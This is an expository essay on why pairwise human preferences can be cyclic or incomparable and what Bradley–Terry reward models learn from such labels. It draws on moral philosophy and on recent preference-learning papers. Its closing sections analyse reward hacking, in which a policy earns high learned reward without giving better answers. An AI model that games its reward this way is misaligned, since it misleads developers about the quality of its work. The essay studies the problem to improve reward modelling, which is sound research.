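She prefers Q to P and R to Q because the preferred answer is shorter in each case, but she prefers P to R because P has two fewer errors. Her rule is defensible, since one small error may matter less than a hundred extra words of reading. Muñoz explains spectrum arguments similarly, using populations as an example. When two populations have a similar average quality of life, the one with more total wellbeing is better, but when the gap in quality is large enough, the one with the higher quality is better. Each population's quality and total stay the same whichever population it is compared with.

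Temkin's view looks strongest where a factor seems to drop out of some comparisons altogether. Suppose one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and an outcome can't be better or worse for a person who wouldn't exist in one of the two. Muñoz gives three possible worlds, with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

| Person | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
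|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

World 1 is better than world 2 because Alan is the only person in both, and he is better off in world 1. World 2 is better than world 3 for Betty, and world 3 is better than world 1 for Chico. Temkin would say that how much Alan's welfare matters depends on which world is the alternative. Muñoz gives each world a fixed list of people's welfare, with a gap for anyone who doesn't exist in it, and ignores anyone who has a gap in either of the worlds being compared.

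The same thing could happen with answers. Suppose one contains code and references, a second contains code and a diagram, and a third contains a diagram and references. A judge who compares only the parts that two answers have in common could prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Muñoz's and Temkin's accounts can fit exactly the same choices. Muñoz shows how to rewrite majority rule in Temkin's terms, by defining a thing's value as the number of dimensions on which it beats the alternative. Answer A then has a value of 2 when compared with B and 1 when compared with C. This single number changes with the alternative, and it produces the same cycle as the fixed list of three.

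Muñoz prefers the fixed lists because he thinks a theory of value should have one dimension for each distinct way a thing can be good. He admits that some philosophers would see only a difference in notation. A developer who has only labels on pairs of answers cannot distinguish the two accounts of the ice example.

### Values that change with the alternative but stay in order

The Essentially Comparative View doesn't have to lead to cycles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued in *Essentially Comparative Concepts* that Temkin's notion combines two separable ideas. Handfield also finds two readings of it. On the weaker reading, an outcome's own features don't determine how good it is. On the stronger reading, even the features of two outcomes together don't determine which is better.

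Handfield invents another word, "fleepish", to show that the weaker reading allows transitivity. One thing is more fleepish than another if it is at least two inches taller, and otherwise the two are unranked. "More fleepish than" is transitive, because if one thing is at least two inches taller than a second, and the second at least two inches taller than a third, the first is at least four inches taller than the third. But things don't have degrees of fleepishness. Objects of 10 and 11 inches are unranked, as are objects of 11 and 12 inches, yet the 12-inch object is more fleepish than the 10-inch one.

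On the stronger reading, Handfield suggests asking which of two outcomes is better given a particular set of options. "Better than" could then be transitive within every set, even if the order changes from one set to another. Temkin's examples don't refute this, because each comparison involves a different pair of options. The philosopher John Cusbert also argues that Temkin's view leaves room for transitivity and complicates the link between goodness and decisions.

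Temkin complains that this kind of transitivity doesn't let us apply conclusions from one decision to another. If apples are better than bananas and bananas are better than carrots in one situation, we can't infer that apples are better than carrots in another. Handfield thinks this limitation is tolerable. With a fixed, finite set of options, transitivity still guarantees that at least one option is no worse than any other, so there is always something reasonable to choose.

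Handfield's proposal does little to protect a reward model that learns from pairs against cyclic labels. Each pair a judge sees is a different set of options, so her labels for A and B, B and C, and C and A can form a cycle even if she would rank all three answers consistently when she saw them together. To learn how she would order the whole set, developers would have to show her all of it, and a language model can produce far more answers than anyone could read.

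Handfield also argues that if things have no degrees of goodness of their own, we have to accept either cycles or unranked pairs. Otherwise we could number the things in order, as with Cresswell's groups, and the numbers would serve as degrees of goodness. He prefers unranked pairs, partly because many philosophers already accept them. Someone who leaves some pairs unranked can also avoid many of the trades that would drain her money by keeping what she has when offered an unranked alternative, whereas someone with cyclic preferences has to act against one of them to escape. Unranked pairs are still a problem for a scalar reward, though, because it has to place every answer on a single scale.

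### The two assumptions in a scalar reward

With the prompt fixed, a scalar reward assumes both that helpfulness depends on the answer alone and that it reduces to one number. The alternative gives four combinations, and only one of them rules out cycles in every case:

| | One number per answer | Several numbers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same beside every alternative | Bradley–Terry rewards: no cycles | Three criteria under majority rule: cycles possible |
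| Changes with the alternative | Number of criteria won against this opponent: cycles possible | Criteria that matter only beside certain answers: cycles possible |

Reward models that give each answer a fixed list of numbers keep the first assumption and drop the second. The comparison can also depend on the reader or judge, so helpfulness can fail to depend on the answer alone even when the alternative makes no difference.

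The right repair depends on which assumption has failed. If the cycle comes from pooling the three single-minded judges, the developer can record who made each judgement and give the reward model that information. This doesn't help with a single judge who counts criteria, because her preferences form a cycle even when the reader and purpose stay the same. Representing her preferences requires a model that keeps track of several criteria. If a judge changes her mind about A and B when C is also shown, the model's input needs to include what else she could see.

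A developer can also decide that the reward should not reproduce a judge's cycle. For example, counting accuracy double puts C below A, although the judge who counts criteria prefers C to A. If Huemer is right, the judge must have made a mistake somewhere, and the weighted scores may be closer to the truth than her labels, but if Temkin is right, there may be no correct order for the scores to match. The developer has to choose the weights in either case, because the labels don't determine them.

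Written instructions to judges can settle some of this in advance. "Choose the more helpful answer" doesn't specify whom the answer should help or how to combine the criteria. A fuller instruction might be to choose the answer that would better help a curious adult with no scientific training, putting accuracy first, using clarity only to break ties in accuracy, and using brevity only to break ties in both. A judge who followed it would rank A first, B second and C third, whether she saw the answers in pairs or all together.

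## When preferences can be written as one number per answer

A judge who puts accuracy first, and uses clarity and brevity only to break ties, ranks the ice answers A, B, C. We can turn her ranking into scores, such as 3, 2 and 1. For a finite set of answers, such scores exist exactly when the preference is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two answers, she either prefers one or judges them equally good. Transitive means that if she judges X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she judges X at least as good as Z.

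### Scores that keep the order

To find the scores, we can give each answer one point for every answer it beats or ties, including itself. The user who cares only about clarity ranks B and its rewording D tied for first, then C, then A, so B and D get four points each, C gets two and A gets one.

The method works for any complete and transitive preference. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X beats or ties everything that Y beats or ties, so X gets at least as many points. If X is strictly better, X gets at least one more point than Y, because X ties itself and Y neither beats nor ties X.

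Scoring each answer by how many answers it beats or ties, including itself, fails for the judge who counts criteria. Each of the three answers about ice beats one other and ties itself, so each gets two points. The scores are therefore equal, although she clearly prefers one answer in every pair.

As with Cresswell's groups, only the order of the points matters, so 100, 3 and 0 would work as well as 4, 2 and 1.

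### An ordering that no scores fit

With infinitely many answers, counting no longer works, and some preferences cannot be written as one number per answer at all. The standard example, which the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1954, is the lexicographic ordering. It ranks things by one quality and uses the next quality only to break ties, as dictionaries do with the letters of words.

Suppose accuracy and clarity could each take any value from 0 to 1, and a judge used clarity only to break ties in accuracy. Suppose also that we could give each answer a single score so that the scores ranked the answers as she did.

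1. For each level of accuracy, take two answers at that level, one with clarity 0 and one with clarity 1. The clearer one has the higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores.
2. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction. Pick one from each gap.
3. Any answer at a higher level of accuracy beats any answer at a lower level, so the gap for the higher level lies wholly above the gap for the lower one. The fractions are therefore all different.
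4. This gives every number from 0 to 1 a fraction of its own. But we can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the numbers from 0 to 1. There are not enough fractions, so the scores can't exist.

The judge's preferences are complete and transitive, so those two conditions don't guarantee that preferences over an infinite set of answers can be written as one number per answer. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticizes finance textbooks, including one by Fama and Miller, for getting this wrong.

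This problem doesn't arise for written answers, because they are made from a finite set of characters. We can list every possible answer, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and assign weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down the list. Each answer's score is the total weight of the answers it is preferred to. Any complete and transitive preference over texts, including the lexicographic one, can therefore be written as one number per answer.

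### The loop test

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards has to equal the log-odds that the first answer beats the second. Rewards of 100, 3 and 0 therefore give very different win probabilities from rewards of 4, 2 and 1, even though both sets rank the answers in the same order.

There is a simple test of whether any rewards can do this. Go round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, adding up the log-odds that each answer beats the next. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the sum is

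(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0,

because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation happens in a loop of any length.

Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct the rewards. We give one answer a reward of 0, then find the reward of any other answer by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first answer. Two chains between the same pair of answers form a loop, so they give the same total. Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that if a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other, and no answer is certain to win any comparison, Bradley–Terry rewards exist if and only if every loop sums to zero. These rewards are unique except for a constant that we can add to all of them.

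In the ice example, each answer beats the next with probability 2/3, so the odds of each win are two to one and the log-odds are ln 2, or about 0.69. The log-odds around the loop sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

We can also state the test in terms of probability. Suppose we draw one label for each of the three pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the labels are as likely to form the circle A over B, B over C, C over A as the opposite circle. In the ice example, the first circle has probability 8/27 and the opposite one 1/27.

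When judges have compared every pair of answers, checking loops of three is enough to tell whether one number per answer can represent the preferences. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, use this fact for comparisons that record how much one item wins by, and the same algebra applies to log-odds. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but their ten rewards provide only nine free numbers, since one fixes the zero point. No rewards can reproduce the other 36 dimensions of the data. Raheja and Pochhi describe reducing comparisons to rewards in training as discarding relational information.

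We have to estimate the probabilities from real labels, so no loop will sum to exactly zero. With 100 independent labels for each ice pair, the standard error of the loop sum would be about 0.37, so a sum of 2.08 would be clearly different from zero. A developer who collects only one label per pair can't test any particular loop.

A judge who prefers A to B every time also fails the conditions, because the log-odds are infinite and no finite rewards give a probability of exactly 1. A large enough gap between the rewards brings the probability as close to 1 as we like, so this rarely matters in practice.

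### Why a clear order is not enough

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. The majority preferences rank the answers A, B, C with no cycle. But the log-odds for each pair are 0.41, and under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of those for A over B and B over C. That sum is 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69 rather than 0.6.

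A simple mix of judges can produce these figures. Suppose one judge in five always ranks the answers A, B, C, and the other four choose at random. For each pair, the consistent judge contributes 0.2 to the probability that the higher-ranked answer is preferred, and the others contribute half of the remaining 0.8, for a total of 0.6.

Careless judging can make the test fail even when there is a true reward behind the labels. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair equal the true difference in value multiplied by how much attention judges give that difference. The test holds if attention is the same for every pair, because the rewards are then the true values on a different scale, but it usually fails if attention varies.

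Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Judges give their full attention when comparing A with B and B with C. But when they compare A with C, most don't notice that trapped air is the wrong explanation, so their attention falls to a quarter of that level. The log-odds are then 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. The sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, even though the majority is right about every pair.

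Passing the test doesn't prove that the rewards are right either. Xing points out that if judges consistently prefer concise answers, their preference acts like a bonus added to each answer's value. The bonuses cancel around every loop, just as the values do. Bradley–Terry rewards then fit the labels perfectly but include the bonus, so a short answer can outrank a better one.

Singh and Davidov show how a clear order can hide a cyclic part. They split any set of pairwise results into a part that scores can produce and a part made only of cycles, and there is exactly one way to do this. With three answers, the cyclic part is the loop sum shared equally among the pairs:

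| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that scores can produce | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Cyclic part | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The cyclic part shifts the preference between A and C toward C, but not enough to reverse it. In the ice example, the part that scores can produce is zero for every pair, so only the cyclic part remains.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

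Statisticians have names for the conditions that are stricter than having a clear order but less strict than fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Each condition below applies whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, each with probability at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that X beats Z with probability at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y, and at least as often as Y beats Z.

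Linear stochastic transitivity is stricter than both. It requires that each answer has a score, and that the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores and always rises with it. The Bradley–Terry model uses σ for this curve, and L. L. Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley–Terry model therefore implies linear stochastic transitivity, which implies the strong condition, which implies the weak one. None of the implications works in reverse. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, the chance that A beats C decides which conditions hold:

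| Chance that A beats C | Weak | Strong | Linear | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | no | no | no | no |
| 0.55 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.60 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.65 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.69 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The row for 0.60 fails the linear condition because A would have to outscore C by twice as much as it outscores B, so A should beat C more often than it beats B.

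The Bradley–Terry model fails much less badly at 0.65 than at 0.33, where no curve would help. At 0.65, one number per answer still works and only the curve is wrong. Changing the curve from σ to Thurstone's would make little difference, since his model also predicts about 0.69.

### Answers that nobody can rank

All of these models assume that preferences are complete, but an even split between two answers may not mean that they are equally good. Judges split evenly between A and B. They preferred E, which is A with a typing error corrected, to A 95% of the time, but they still split evenly between E and B.

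The philosopher Joseph Raz used the same pattern to argue that some options can't be ranked. His example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the idea is older than Raz, and in 1958 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce credited a version about preferences to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument. Here is how it applies to the ice answers.

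1. A is neither more nor less helpful than B.
2. E is more helpful than A.
3. E is not more helpful than B, because correcting a typing error doesn't settle whether accuracy matters more than clarity.
4. If A and B were equally helpful, anything more helpful than A would also be more helpful than B. By step 2, E would be more helpful than B, which contradicts step 3.
5. So A is not more helpful than B, less helpful than B, or equally helpful.

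People who think that every pair can be ranked usually reject the premises. One of the answers may be better even though we don't know which. Or "more helpful" may be vague, as D'Ambrosio and Hedden think "healthier" is. In that case steps 1 and 3 are neither true nor false, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Some philosophers also hold that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things is at least as tall, good or helpful as the other.

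If we accept the argument, we still have to decide how A and B are related. The simplest answer is that they are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, adds that things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect. A and B are easy to compare for accuracy and clarity, so at most they are incomparable for overall helpfulness.

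Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. But she thinks they are comparable. To support this, she imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. She argues that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the sculptor before him is comparable with Mozart too, and so on back to Michelangelo.

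Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague, so the chain may be like the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Elson grants that Chang saw the danger, but argues that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. I find the objection persuasive, because the chain needs every small step to preserve comparability, and our intuitions about small steps are unreliable when a term is vague.

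### Whether a range of numbers would do

One number per answer can't represent parity. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, notes that one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, and that these relations match better, worse and equally good, leaving none for parity.

Her article discusses the philosopher Joshua Gert's proposal to give each thing a range of numbers. One thing is better than another if its whole range lies above the other's. If the ranges overlap, neither is better, and they aren't equal either. This can represent the small improvement. Suppose A runs from 4 to 5, E from 5.1 to 6, and B from 3 to 7. Then E is better than A, but neither is better than, worse than, or equal to B, because both overlap with it.

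Ranges can't represent these judgements if we can also improve B slightly. Let G be B with a clumsy sentence rewritten, so that G is more helpful than B but not more helpful than A. E's range is wholly above A's but not wholly above B's, so the top of B's range must be higher than the top of A's. G's range is wholly above B's but not wholly above A's, so the top of A's range must be higher than the top of B's, which is a contradiction.

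Chang rejects Gert's rule. She argues that, under reasonable assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges could allow for parity, and that even this rule has a consequence we might want to deny. Separate numbers for accuracy and clarity work better than ranges. If one answer is more helpful than another exactly when it is at least as good on both and better on one, E beats A but not B, and G beats B but not A.

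### What a forced choice records

A judge who has to pick one of two answers can't report any of this. Her label is the same whether she thinks one answer is clearly better or has no idea how to choose. The relation between A and B starts to show only when judges also compare E with B:

| How A and B compare | Labels for A against B | Labels for E against B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally helpful | Even split | E wins about as often as it beats A |
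| Incomparable | Arbitrary choices, perhaps an even split | Much the same as A against B |
| On a par | Either choice is reasonable, perhaps an even split | Much the same as A against B |
| One is better, but judges miss the difference | Near an even split | Near an even split |

Slightly improving one answer can separate a real tie from the other three cases, but labels alone won't separate those three from one another. Incomparability and parity differ only in what makes the choice hard. Xing is more worried about the last row, in which an even split hides a large difference, because a subtly misleading answer may produce this result. Giving judges more time or pointing out the error could reveal the difference, but neither should change the split much if A and B really are on a par.

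The middle rows are qualified with "perhaps" because when the merits of two answers don't settle a choice, something else does, such as which answer came first on the screen or which was longer. If that influence is consistent, the split won't be even, and a scalar reward will count the influence as helpfulness.

An even split can also come from judges with firm preferences. According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, X is better than Y if reason requires us to prefer X, and the two are on a par if we may reasonably prefer either. If A and B are on a par, half the judges could firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B without anyone making a mistake. Asking the same judges again would distinguish them from judges who are guessing, who would often change their answers.

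Forced choices can also create cycles that don't reflect any judge's preferences. Suppose a judge prefers E to A and picks at random whenever B is one of the two answers. If she labels each of the three pairs once, her labels form a cycle one time in four. If A and B were truly equal and she preferred E to each of them 95% of the time, a cycle would appear about one time in twenty.

Averaging over many such labels removes the randomness, but the Bradley–Terry model still does not fit. The loop from E to A to B and back to E sums to 2.94, more than in the ice cycle, although no majority prefers A to B or B to E. Stochastic transitivity is a poor guide here because whether it holds depends on tiny differences in win rates. With exactly even splits, A ties B and B ties E but E beats A, so even the weak condition fails. If B beat A 51% of the time and E beat B 52% of the time, the strong condition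 would hold, but the loop would still sum to about 2.8.

A developer could let judges say "equally good" or "I can't rank these" as well as choosing a side. Counting both verdicts as half a win for each answer, the usual treatment of ties, would lose the difference between the two verdicts. Keeping it requires a model that can leave two answers unranked, which a scalar reward can't do.

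## What a reward model learns from comparisons

Training gives every answer a score, even when no set of scores fits the judges' preferences. The scores are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer asked judges to compare. The labels also don't determine some features of the scores at all, and these features can do damage when a policy trains on the scores.

### What one label does

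Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the labels. For one label, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. It is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if the loser's is higher by 2.

If each response's reward were a separate parameter, one update would raise the winner's reward and lower the loser's by the same amount, a small step size times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the winner. The rewards therefore move more when the result is less expected. With a step size of 0.1, each reward would move by 0.012 if p = 0.88, by 0.05 if p = 0.5, and by 0.088 if p = 0.12. Elo ratings in chess change by the same rule after each game.

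A real reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so updating them on one label about ice also shifts the scores of answers to other prompts. This is why it can score answers that no judge has seen.

When judges disagree about a pair, their judgements move the gap between the two rewards in opposite directions. Suppose judges prefer A to B two times in three, and A's reward is 0.69 higher than B's. Each win for A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 1/3, and each win for B narrows it by an amount proportional to 2/3. A wins twice as often, so the changes cancel.

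If every label for a pair has the same winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4. The gap stays finite only because similar pairs have the opposite winner or because the developer stops training.

### When winners and losers are independent

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. Each record in a preference dataset has a prompt, a winner and a loser. They show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when some positive function h satisfies

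(frequency of y₁ beating y₂) / (frequency of y₂ beating y₁) = h(x, y₁) / h(x, y₂)

for every pair that judges compared. The reward is then the logarithm of h. This condition is equivalent to the loop test, in which the log-odds around every loop must sum to zero.

One way to satisfy it is to draw the winners and losers independently. Suppose that, for each prompt, winners come from one distribution and losers from another, and knowing the winner tells us nothing about the loser. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of its share of winners divided by its share of losers. Here is an invented dataset about the ice answers:

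| Answer | Share of winners | Share of losers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 |

A beats B in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of records, and B beats A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The odds in A's favor are 2.5 to one, so the gap between their rewards is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or ≈ 0.92. A beats C in 25% of records and loses to it in 4%, which gives odds of 6.25 to one, or 2.5 squared, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

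The cyclic preferences fail this condition. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, each answer makes up a third of the winners and a third of the losers. Under independence, every pair would split evenly, so B would be the loser in half of A's wins. Instead, B is the loser in two thirds of them.

Independence between winners and losers is sufficient but not necessary for preferences to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if preferences fit the model, then some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but the developer's own dataset may be a different one. In ordinary datasets, judges never compare an answer with itself, so if A is the winner, we know that A isn't the loser. Winners and losers are therefore dependent, even if the judges' choices fit the model perfectly.

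A developer can also make winners and losers independent by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model then fits, but the reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer. If the strong model uses more bullet points, the reward will go up with bullet points, whether or not they make answers more helpful.

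Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when a developer makes each winner by editing the loser. For example, answer E is A with a typing error corrected, and the judges' choices among E, A and B failed the loop test. But editing alone does not cause the misfit. If judges had compared E only with A, there would have been no loop, and some pair of rewards would have matched E's win rate, whatever it was. Many datasets contain only two answers to each prompt, so a Bradley–Terry model with a free reward for every answer would fit them perfectly, but that fit would not show whether judges' preferences form cycles.

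### The closest fit

When the preferences do not fit, Pukdee and colleagues show what training finds instead. They prove that the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's predictions. For a pair with true probability p and predicted probability q, the divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With unlimited labels, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, among those the network can represent. The closest model has the lowest average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. The divergence for a pair is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the true probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry model that the network can represent,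 training recovers them for every pair that judges compared.

In the ice example, if judges compare the three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives all three answers the same reward. From equal rewards, A's wins against B raise its score exactly as much as its losses to C lower it, and the same is true of B and C. The model then predicts 1/2 for every pair, where the true probability is 2/3. The divergence is

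2/3 × log(4/3) + 1/3 × log(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats per comparison,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

This difference is small compared with the total loss of 0.69, most of which comes from real disagreement among the judges. Even a model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.64. A developer who looked only at the average loss might not notice the problem. Over 100 comparisons, though, the true probabilities would typically make the labels nearly 300 times as likely as the fitted model does. The fitted model is also no better than a coin toss at picking the winner, while someone who knew the cycle would be right two times in three.

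The result changes if judges compare some pairs more often than others. For example, if they compare A with C only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the closest fit gives A a reward of 0.52, B a reward of 0, and C a reward of −0.52.

| Pair | True chance that the first wins | Prediction with equal numbers of comparisons | Prediction when A and C rarely meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% | 50% | 63% |
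| B against C | 67% | 50% | 63% |
| A against C | 33% | 50% | 74% |

The model now ranks A well above C, although two-thirds of judges prefer C. The average divergence falls from 0.057 to about 0.02 nats because the average gives little weight to the pair that the model gets badly wrong. If judges had rarely compared A with B instead, B would have ranked first, and if they had rarely compared B with C, C would have. When preferences form a cycle, the developer's choice of which pairs to compare can decide which answer gets the highest reward.

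Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data. They took preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that they no longer fit it, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry fit the same. They then trained on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons of each kind. With the most data, both sets of learned scores were close to the same target, with a typical error of 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the altered ones. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More labels of the same kind would not remove most of the 6.6-point error, because no set of scores fits the altered preferences exactly.

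### Margin and connectivity

When labels are limited, the learned scores differ from the closest fit. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how much this harms the ranking.

The margin is the gap between the target rewards of two answers. If the learned gap is wrong by less than the margin, the two answers stay in the right order. An error of 0.5 in the learned gap can't reverse two answers whose target rewards differ by 2, but it can reverse two that differ by 0.1.

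Connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the training data determine the reward gaps that matter when the developer uses the model. Suppose that three answers, A, B and C, each have their own free reward, and that we care equally about all of them. The answers are points on a graph, and a line joins two points if judges compared them. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the connectivity is 3. If they never compare A with C, it falls to 1.5, because that gap can then be estimated only through B. If they compare only A with B, it is 0, and no amount of such data can place C in the ranking. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

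Large margins and high connectivity can conflict. Easy comparisons, such as a good answer against nonsense, have large margins but give little information about which of two good answers is better. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how strong the losing answers were. Very weak and very strong losers both led to low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

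They also trained a small scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for each of four real datasets, using 10,000 comparisons per dataset. They tested all four layers on the same set of general instructions from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
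| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (answers from online forums) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave higher accuracy than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But HH-RLHF, with nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a similar margin, gave no higher accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other differences between the datasets. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model.

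### What the labels leave open

Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer about ice and subtracting 5 from the reward of every answer about income tax would leave the loss the same. So if an answer to one prompt has a reward of 3 and an answer to another has a reward of 1, that doesn't mean the first answer is better. The difference may come from the network's starting weights or details of its training.

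A developer can use a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the highest-scoring of ten answers to each prompt. Keeping every answer that scores above 2 is less reliable, because the same cutoff can be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* recommends Bradley–Terry models only for picking the best answer to each prompt.

In principle, it doesn't matter for training a policy either. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

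(probability under the starting policy) × e^(r(x, y)/λ).

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the exponential of each reward by the same factor. This factor cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1.

A more serious problem arises when the answers to one prompt fall into groups that judges never compare with each other. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. A developer may generate one batch of helpful answers and another of refusals, and ask judges to compare only within each batch. Judges may compare step-by-step answers with each other and direct answers with each other, but never one kind with the other. Or a language model may label the easy pairs while people label the hard ones.

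Suppose judges compare long explanations of why ice floats only with other long explanations, and one-sentence answers only with other one-sentence answers. We can then raise the reward of every short answer by the same amount, however large, without changing the loss. The labels show which long answer and which short answer is best, but not whether a user would be better off with a long answer or a short one.

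In practice the offset between the groups is partly constrained, because the network shares weights across prompts. If judges compared long and short answers to other questions, the network may apply that preference to the ice question. The offset then depends on how well that preference generalises, since no label about ice can correct it.

### How a wrong offset misleads the policy

Reward hacking is the term for a policy that earns high rewards without giving better answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who work at Apple, derive a formula that connects it with errors in the reward. Let r* be the true reward and N the error, so that the learned reward is r* + N. The true reward that the policy loses by training on the learned reward is

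Cov( r*, w × (1 − e^(N/λ) / E*[e^(N/λ)]) ), where w = e^(r*/λ) / E[e^(r*/λ)].

The covariance and E average over answers from the starting policy, and E* over answers from the policy trained on the true reward. If N is the same for every answer to a prompt, the fraction equals 1 and the policy loses nothing. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt matter, including a wrong offset between groups.

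For example, suppose the starting policy writes long and short answers equally often. Every long answer deserves a reward of 1 and every short one 0, but the reward model has learned the reverse. If judges never compared a long answer with a short one, both sets of rewards fit the labels equally well. With a penalty of λ = 1, training on the true reward would produce a policy that writes long answers 73% of the time. Training on the learned reward would produce one that writes them 27% of the time, which is worse than the starting policy. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.25, the figures are 98% and 2%.

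Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that this explains why earlier experiments found that reward hacking gets worse as developers weaken the penalty. They also prove that, when rewards are bounded, the lost reward is at most a constant times the typical size of the error. The constant grows quickly as λ falls, so the guarantee is weak for small λ, where it would be most useful.

An error in the learned reward doesn't always reduce the true reward a policy earns, because the effect depends on whether the error favours the wrong answers as well as on its size. If the learned rewards for long and short answers were 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the policy with λ = 1 would write long answers 88% of the time, up from 73%. It would earn more true reward, although it would move further from the starting policy.

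The result assumes that the policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective, but in the paper's experiments two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of that optimum. On a safety task, they raised the reward by about 2.1, while the highest possible gain was 2.76. The experiments measured how efficiently different methods raise a given reward, and did not test the link between errors and reward hacking. The formula also assumes a true reward r* that captures a user's preferences perfectly, and no such reward exists for the judge whose preferences about ice are circular.

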